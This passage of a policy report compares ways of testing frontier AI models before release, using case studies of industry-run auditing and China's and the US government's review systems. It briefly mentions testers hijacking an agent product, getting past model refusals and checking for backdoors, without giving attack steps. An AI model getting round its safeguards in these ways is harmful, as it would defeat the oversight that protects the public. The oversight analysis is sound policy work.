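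If the default is prohibition, the same order would leave the safest models waiting longest, so officials should instead clear those quickly and spend the remaining time on the others. A law could also combine the two defaults by releasing low-risk models when time runs out and holding high-risk ones until officials decide. If four of every ten models were classed as high-risk, reviewing them would take 120 of the 147 available team-days.

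### Review periods and the pace of releases

The US voluntary programme allows up to 30 days, and one Senate bill would give testers access for 45 days. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for further AI development. That wait would not apply to the model's release, but it is a useful upper figure for comparison.

The table below assumes that five developers share the ten releases equally, so each releases a new model about every 25 days. The last column uses METR's estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

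| Period | Models under review at once | New models from the same developer during the review | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
| 60 days | 12 | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 18 | 3.7 | 1.8 times |

A developer would have its next model ready before even a 30-day review ended. With a 90-day review, it might have three newer models by the time officials approved the first. Customers would wait less if testing began while the company was still doing its own final checks.

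These are short periods by the standards of drug regulation. An FDA pilot programme aims to review some drugs in one to two months, and the consumer group Public Citizen called those timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short". FDA reviewers also start with the results of clinical trials the company has already run. A government AI tester may have to run much of the experiment itself in the same time, although software tests take far less time than trials on patients.

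A longer review might also lead companies to release models less often. If a 90-day review led each of the five developers to submit one model every 90 days instead of every 25, the office would receive fewer than three models every 49 days. Each of three teams could then spend 54 days on a model without falling behind. Customers would get fewer, larger upgrades, and testers would have time to examine each one properly. But developers would keep building models between submissions and could use them internally, so the gap between the models officials had tested and the companies' best models would grow.

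## An experiment and case histories of industry-run testing

Testers need both enough time and a reason to report bad news. Several AI proposals would let developers choose and pay the outside organisations that check them. Many other industries work this way, and researchers ran a randomised trial of an alternative in one of them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution in the air and wastewater. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any who filed false reports.

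But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than a proper audit would have cost. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. By random draw, 233 came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes at once:

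1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

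Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement came mainly from better incentives.

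Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it almost in half. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

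The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly too high. Honest testing of AI models would likewise have little effect on a developer if nobody could act on the results.

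The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without auditing any better, and back-checks would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. A law that copied only the central fund might therefore not achieve the 80% improvement.

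Gujarat has since extended the reforms to the whole state. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits which factory. Factories pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price. AI developers could fund their own testing in the same way, without choosing the tester or negotiating the fee.

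### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who act for the government while the company pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA staff, only 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing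 employees who held this authority.

These employees had divided loyalties. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% said they had faced "undue pressure". Some raised within Boeing their safety concerns about the MAX but did not pass them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It had the legal power to refuse approval but lacked the information to know that it should. A law that leaves AI testing to developers and gives officials only an emergency power to intervene could fail in the same way.

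Giving the FAA more of the work would not have been enough. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Penalties were also small compared with Boeing's gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion in 2018. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement.

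Delegation also has a better record than the MAX suggests. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Delegation works best for familiar, low-risk parts, which the manufacturer's engineers often know better than any official could. MCAS was new software that could move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots, so the FAA had good reason to examine it directly. Frontier AI models keep gaining new abilities, which leaves much less routine work to delegate.

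Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA testing even after the crashes. The FAA was using a simulator to test how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, as part of returning the MAX to service.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work at a maker of large airliners, and it lets the agency fine companies that interfere with that work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. Before delegating the safety assessment of a critical system, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

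The reform kept delegation but made it harder for a company to hide a problem or pressure its employees. It seems to have helped, though not enough. In February 2024, an expert panel reported that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder but still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. That was a manufacturing fault, so it provides little evidence about whether the new rules for approving designs work.

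### Stockbrokers and the limits of private power

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for FINRA, but a firm that dislikes its examiner can't hire a different one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties.

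This arrangement lets private staff do a great deal of routine supervision, but both layers can fail to act on the same problem. Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud collapsed in 2009. FINRA's own review found that FINRA had received credible warnings years earlier but had failed to investigate them properly, partly because its staff doubted they had authority over the investments. The SEC also failed to act, although its examiners had suspected a fraud since 1997.

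A lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, has tested how much power a private regulator like FINRA can have. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022 for misusing customers' money. In 2023 FINRA began a faster expulsion case, alleging that Alpine had ignored an order to stop. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not allow a private body to use this much government power without proper supervision.

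In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine through the faster process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought expulsion would probably destroy the firm before the SEC could hear an appeal. They let the rest of FINRA's case go ahead. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's challenge in 2025. The appeals court's ruling was preliminary, so how much power FINRA can have remains an open question.

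A private AI body could therefore test models and recommend a ban, but it would be safer for a government agency to review the ban before it took effect. Courts might uphold a short hold without that review, since a few weeks' delay would harm a large AI developer less than expulsion would harm a small broker.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The companies feared that another accident at the worst-run plant could shut down every plant. INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the heads of its member companies but does not publish them. A bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

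INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each site and can shut a plant down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the top executives left.

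Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC's stricter rules and the companies' growing experience would also have helped. Neither body prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection.

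AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's incentives, because a catastrophe caused by one of them could bring severe restrictions on all. But most power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show each other their problems without losing customers. AI companies would have much more to lose by doing the same. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Elon Musk had suggested letting American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

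### Private assessors for government cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services for US government agencies since 2011. A cloud company chooses and pays an accredited private assessor, who tests the service against a public federal standard. A government agency then decides whether to authorise the service. The company must keep scanning for weaknesses and have a new assessment every year.

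FedRAMP's public standard makes it easier for agencies to rely on each other's decisions, and its several hundred services provide enough work for dozens of assessors. But authorisation has often taken a year or more and does not guarantee good security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email from the State and Commerce departments, although the service had FedRAMP authorisation. The State Department discovered the attack itself. A government review board called the break-in preventable and recommended that FedRAMP be able to re-examine a service after a serious incident.

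### What made the difference

| Case | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who writes the standard | Who re-checks | Can the state step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Government | Almost nobody | Yes, but with bad information |
| Gujarat, trial | Central fund | Random draw | Government | Independent engineers | Yes |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing | Mostly Boeing | FAA | A small FAA office | Yes, but with poor information |
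| FINRA | Member firms | FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | SEC | Yes |
| INPO | Member companies | INPO | INPO, on top of NRC rules | NRC's own inspectors | Yes |
| FedRAMP | Cloud company | Cloud company | Government | Agency reviews the assessor's report | Only for government use |

Only the Gujarat study had a control group, and the other cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Industry funding doesn't seem to rule out effective oversight, since INPO's members pay for its work. Letting the company under review choose its own tester looks riskier. Publishing a standard helps outsiders notice if it is lenient, but Gujarat's auditors had clear numerical limits and still cheated until somebody repeated their measurements.

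The government had the power to act in every case, including Boeing's, but used it best when it had its own source of information, such as the NRC's inspectors or Gujarat's back-checks.

Back-checks could work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer may get different readings. By contrast, two AI testers can examine the same copy of a model with the same tools and amount of computing power. Their results will still vary a little by chance, but a large gap would be hard for the first tester to explain. Back-checks are much less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a company manages its risks well enough.

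### Who could test AI models

Many private groups already evaluate AI, from small nonprofits to the defence contractor Booz Allen. But demand is growing quickly, now that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Some of the tests grew out of efforts to market new models.

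Some White House officials and AI executives also think the established evaluators are too close to the leading companies to be independent. Critics have singled out people at METR, including a lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and its spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

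A rule that covered only funding would miss ties like these. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between AI companies and auditors observe a cooling-off period. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. These are good ideas, but a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Requiring disclosure, and keeping people off cases that involve a former employer or a relative, would exclude fewer of them.

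The critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. This objection is weaker than one based on a financial conflict, because people who worry about a risk often choose to work on it. The objection also shows a danger in letting officials pick the testers, since an administration could exclude organisations whose views it dislikes. Publishing the qualifications for testers and then choosing at random from everyone who meets them, as in Gujarat, would limit the influence of both officials and companies. Anthropic's June framework also raised the idea of random assignment.

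### How much an audit can prove

An audit can mean anything from a quick test to a long investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence each kind deserves:

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular AI system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is about the best that anyone does today.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole.
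- AAL-3 and AAL-4 lead towards continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they could gain from more demand for audits, but they are frank about the limits of current audits.

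A law that requires an "independent audit" without specifying a level might produce only an AAL-1 audit, which leaves the public relying mostly on the developer's word, much as the FAA did with MCAS. Government testers would face the same technical limits as private ones, but Congress could give them a legal right to demand documents and question employees. Private auditors would have to negotiate this access unless the law gave it to them too.

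### RAND's four models

At the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They were interested in protecting AI from theft and tampering, rather than in testing what models can do, but the question of who should enforce the rules is much the same. They compare three compliance systems and a fourth option that relies mainly on self-regulation:

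| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for sale to federal agencies, based on FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The low rating for industry certification makes sense because companies could refuse to join. INPO's record suggests that an industry body can do better when its members can't easily leave and a strong regulator backs it. A developer with no government customers could ignore the federal approval model, and an open-weight developer might have little reason to take part.

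Mitch and colleagues say the choice between government enforcement and a lighter system should depend on how dangerous frontier AI is and how well the market already controls the danger. People who expect catastrophic harm have good reason to prefer government enforcement, while those who think serious harm is unlikely may prefer the lighter system, which would cost developers less.

### Private assessors or government testers

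Private assessors, such as the verification organisations in California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, could take on extra work when several models need testing at once. Because there are only about five frontier developers, assessors would have good reason to please each client. Assigning assessors at random and paying them a fixed fee would remove most of this pressure.

A simple calculation shows how much government work private testing would save. With about 75 covered models a year and 30-day reviews, the government needs about seven teams to test them all. If private assessors did the reviews and the government repeated a random 20%, as in Gujarat, it would repeat 15 a year:

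15 × 30 = 450 team-days

This is a little more than one team can do in a year, so the government would need two. Private testing would save the government five teams, but developers would have to pay for the private teams, and the government would need extra staff to license the assessors and hear complaints about them.

Re-checking only 20% of reports would also be risky. It should discourage habitual cheating, since an assessor who softened five reports would have a 67% chance of a re-check on at least one, but someone who softened a single report would have an 80% chance of escaping. Gujarat could tolerate an occasional false reading because one reading rarely determined how much harm pollution did. With AI, one false report could put a catastrophic model on the market. The government should therefore re-check all the models that look most dangerous, though each re-check reduces what it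 saves by using private assessors.

Direct government testing is therefore the better choice for any test that could stop a release, as long as Congress pays for enough testers. It's also simpler when a test uses classified information about weapons. The main risk is that officials favour a company or give in to political pressure, as FAA managers seem to have done with Boeing. Published pass marks and repeat tests by outsiders would make both harder.

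Private auditors are better suited to examining a company's security, internal use of models and handling of incidents. This work continues all year and doesn't have to delay a release. They could also test models when the government's teams are fully booked, if the government assigns the auditors and sets their fees. The case for private testing would be considerably stronger if the number of covered developers grew from five to 50, because each auditor would depend less on any single client.

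## China's review of AI services before release

China already combines a published standard, company testing and government approval. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public. Reviewers look mainly for forbidden content, so the Chinese system is better evidence of how an approval system runs than of whether one would catch a dangerous model.

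### Which services need permission

The rules, known as the Interim Measures, contain no compute or capability threshold. Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with several Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that officials read this phrase broadly, to cover nearly all chatbots and image generators open to the public and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

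Internal research and use are exempt, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, was much stricter. It would have required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the CAC softened the final version in July.

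App stores help enforce the licensing requirements. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services without the required licences, according to the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*.

### From the company's test to a filing number

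The Measures call the procedure a "filing", a term taken from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days *after* its service starts. The CAC later added a second filing for large generative models. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the algorithm filing is largely a formality, while the large-model filing can involve several rounds of official testing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, also describe a "dual filing" requirement.

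The Guangzhou government's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* sets out six steps for a large model:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which cover matters such as training data, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It assesses its own service, writes a report and sets up test accounts for officials.
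4. It sends the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
6. The national office reviews everything again. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number. Otherwise the company has to start the filing over.

The company must provide test accounts with and without its additional content controls, so officials can see how much of the service's good behaviour depends on those controls. Testers of frontier models would want the same comparison.

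A company can hire an outside assessor for its own test. Bit Wise's lawyers say the CAC may also be outsourcing some official tests, but they don't identify the testers. Accounts conflict on whether provincial offices always test services themselves or sometimes just forward the paperwork. Practice may differ between provinces.

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's review amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought it was a licensing system, because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, which officials get access to before launch and can keep offline.

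Chinese regulators rarely need to refuse outright, because a company that doesn't pass keeps adjusting its model and resubmitting it, sometimes for a long time. Meanwhile, the company has no final decision to challenge.

### What the published standard requires

The first detailed version of the test was *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The new standard is formally only a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filings. Companies that have to pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax,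 helped draft the new standard alongside universities and government institutes.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes its own test questions, which it must update at least once a month.

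| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers safe |
| Model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row is a good idea because a model that refused every question would pass the first two tests but fail this one, which includes questions about China's history, customs and ethnic groups. An American test of biological safeguards could similarly limit how often a model may refuse legitimate biology questions.

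The 90% pass mark is an average across all 31 risks, so a model can pass even if it does very badly on one of them. The standard requires only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give an unsafe answer to all 50 about separatism and still score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test, since failing to refuse 20 of 500 questions would leave a refusal rate of 96%. Chinese officials would probably notice such a model in their own tests. But a frontier standard should have a separate pass mark for each danger, so that a good score on cyberattacks can't make up for a bad one on pathogens.

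Companies also say that officials ask for much more than the published minimum. A *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions (10 to 35 times the standard's minimum), plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Woo reported in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help companies pass.

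A public standard therefore tells Chinese companies what to prepare for, but it doesn't limit what officials can demand.

### How many services have passed

The CAC publishes regular counts of successful filings:

| Period | New filings | Total at end of period | New filings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2023 | 64 | 64 | — |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 37 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 24 |
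| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 36 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures appear in Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and the 2025 figures in MLex (2026), *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*. The 2026 rows combine two Digital Policy Alert notices, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* and the later *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

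Approvals became more frequent during 2024. Cui gives a cumulative total of 188 as of August, which works out at about 15 new filings a month before then and 28 a month afterwards. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. The promise may have helped, but more companies may also have been applying.

No comparable figures exist for failures. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

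Local subsidies inflate the counts too. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Local governments also cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. These incentives could put pressure on provincial reviewers to approve local companies' filings, so the national office has good reason to check their work.

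### How long companies wait

The official counts don't include waiting times. Qian estimates that a company usually waits two to five months for a new or modified model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the tests had taken months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The company must have spent some of that time fixing its model rather than waiting for reviewers.

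The large-model filing doesn't appear to have a review deadline, and the Guangzhou government's guide gives none. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* says a review takes up to 30 working days, but this refers to the ordinary algorithm filing, and AppInChina is a vendor, not an official source. A large model seems to face an open-ended review and to remain prohibited until it is approved.

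It isn't clear whether the wait has become shorter. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. Monthly approvals have risen since then, but officials could be handling more applications with the same delay. Qian's estimate, from records up to November 2025, is still several months. At 37 approvals a month and a wait of two to five months, between 74 and 185 applications that eventually succeed would be in progress at any time.

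A company whose app directly uses a model that has already passed now only has to register the app with the local office, without submitting a security assessment report. This change has clearly reduced the national office's workload. Local offices had registered about 105 such apps by the end of 2024 and 435 a year later. An American law could use a similar shortcut for products that add nothing dangerous to a tested model.

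### One filing for many models

Chinese developers can tolerate a wait of several months because they rarely have to repeat it. Qian found that the registry lists families of models and generally doesn't show updates. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share a single entry. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* dates DeepSeek's first algorithm registration to June 2024, seven months before the company launched R1, the model that made it famous.

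Under the national standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment after an important update. But they do the assessment themselves, so the public depends on them to do it properly.

This arrangement makes some sense for censorship, because a company can apply the same keyword filters to each new version. It would work badly for catching dangerous abilities, which are most likely to appear in a new version. If an American law required a full review of every major upgrade, developers would face a wait as long as China's for each one.

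### Whether newer rules cover frontier risks

The 2025 standard covers frontier dangers only indirectly. One of its 31 risks is content that endangers someone's physical or mental health, so instructions for making a poison would presumably count as unsafe. Companies also have to check their models for backdoors. But the standard doesn't require an uplift study, a test of the model's hacking ability or any test for loss of control. A model could pass by refusing to answer dangerous questions, even if a skilled attacker could easily get round those refusals.

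Several newer measures address these risks more directly. Emergency guidance updated in September 2025 covers AI-generated cyberattacks and recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This monitoring would help a company respond to an attack, but it isn't a test before release. The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, now directs the state to strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The amendment could support stricter testing later, but it sets no threshold for developers to meet.

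Separate rules have required services to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Companies must also submit proof of an ethics review with their algorithm filing, as Geopolitechs explains in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

Agents may be the first area to get stricter security rules. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes official opinions on AI agents from the CAC and two other agencies, and a planned mandatory security standard for agents that was not yet final in May. In October, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gave China's regime the top score, three, for its control of models and outputs, but zero for its control of agents.

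Official interest in catastrophic risks has grown, but most commitments so far are voluntary. Singer and Sheehan report that 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments around the time of R1's release, similar to those companies worldwide had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In November 2026, a World Internet Conference report recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, but the report doesn't represent the position of any company or government.

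A general AI law could make such tests compulsory. It has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023, and in July 2026 China's main economic planning agency called for faster work on it, according to Merits & Tree. The CAC could use its existing filing system and test accounts for the new tests. But it would also need biologists and security experts to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because its reviews so far have mostly involved judging whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable.

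## How US government testing of AI models has worked

The US government has specialists who test whether AI models can help people with weapons and hacking, but no law requires developers to submit models to them. Companies have taken part voluntarily since 2024. In June 2026, however, the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied with it.

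### CAISI's agreements and capacity

CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

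*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly describes how the tests work. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

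By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total seems to include tests done after release, and NIST doesn't give separate figures for tests done before and after. If CAISI did all of the evaluations after signing the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. If 75 models a year were covered, it would need to do more than six a month.

CAISI has a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI Action Plan gives it, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. A bigger budget would pay for more computing power at once, but staffing may be harder to fix because CAISI has to compete for staff with the companies it tests. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into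 government. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

Hatheway also doubts that CAISI is independent enough. It relies on voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating, and it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. They would be freer to publish bad news, but they would need a legal right of access, since a company could refuse them even more easily than it could refuse CAISI.

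There is little public evidence that CAISI's findings change what companies release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix made an existing product safer but didn't delay a launch. Some effects may not be public, because a developer can fix a problem before release without announcing it.

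### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The order that Trump signed on 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing programme with three parts:

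1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, determines which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
2. Developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
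3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, against attack.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that gave substantial help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The order limits the government's early access to 30 days. It doesn't require officials to decide anything by the end of that period, so it sets no default outcome for a missed deadline. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does.

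According to the Federal Register text, nothing in the order's testing section authorises a licensing requirement, but that wording doesn't prohibit one under another law. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service says the programme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about the best models in federal computer systems would give hackers another target. The order provides no new money.

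### Who checks the NSA?

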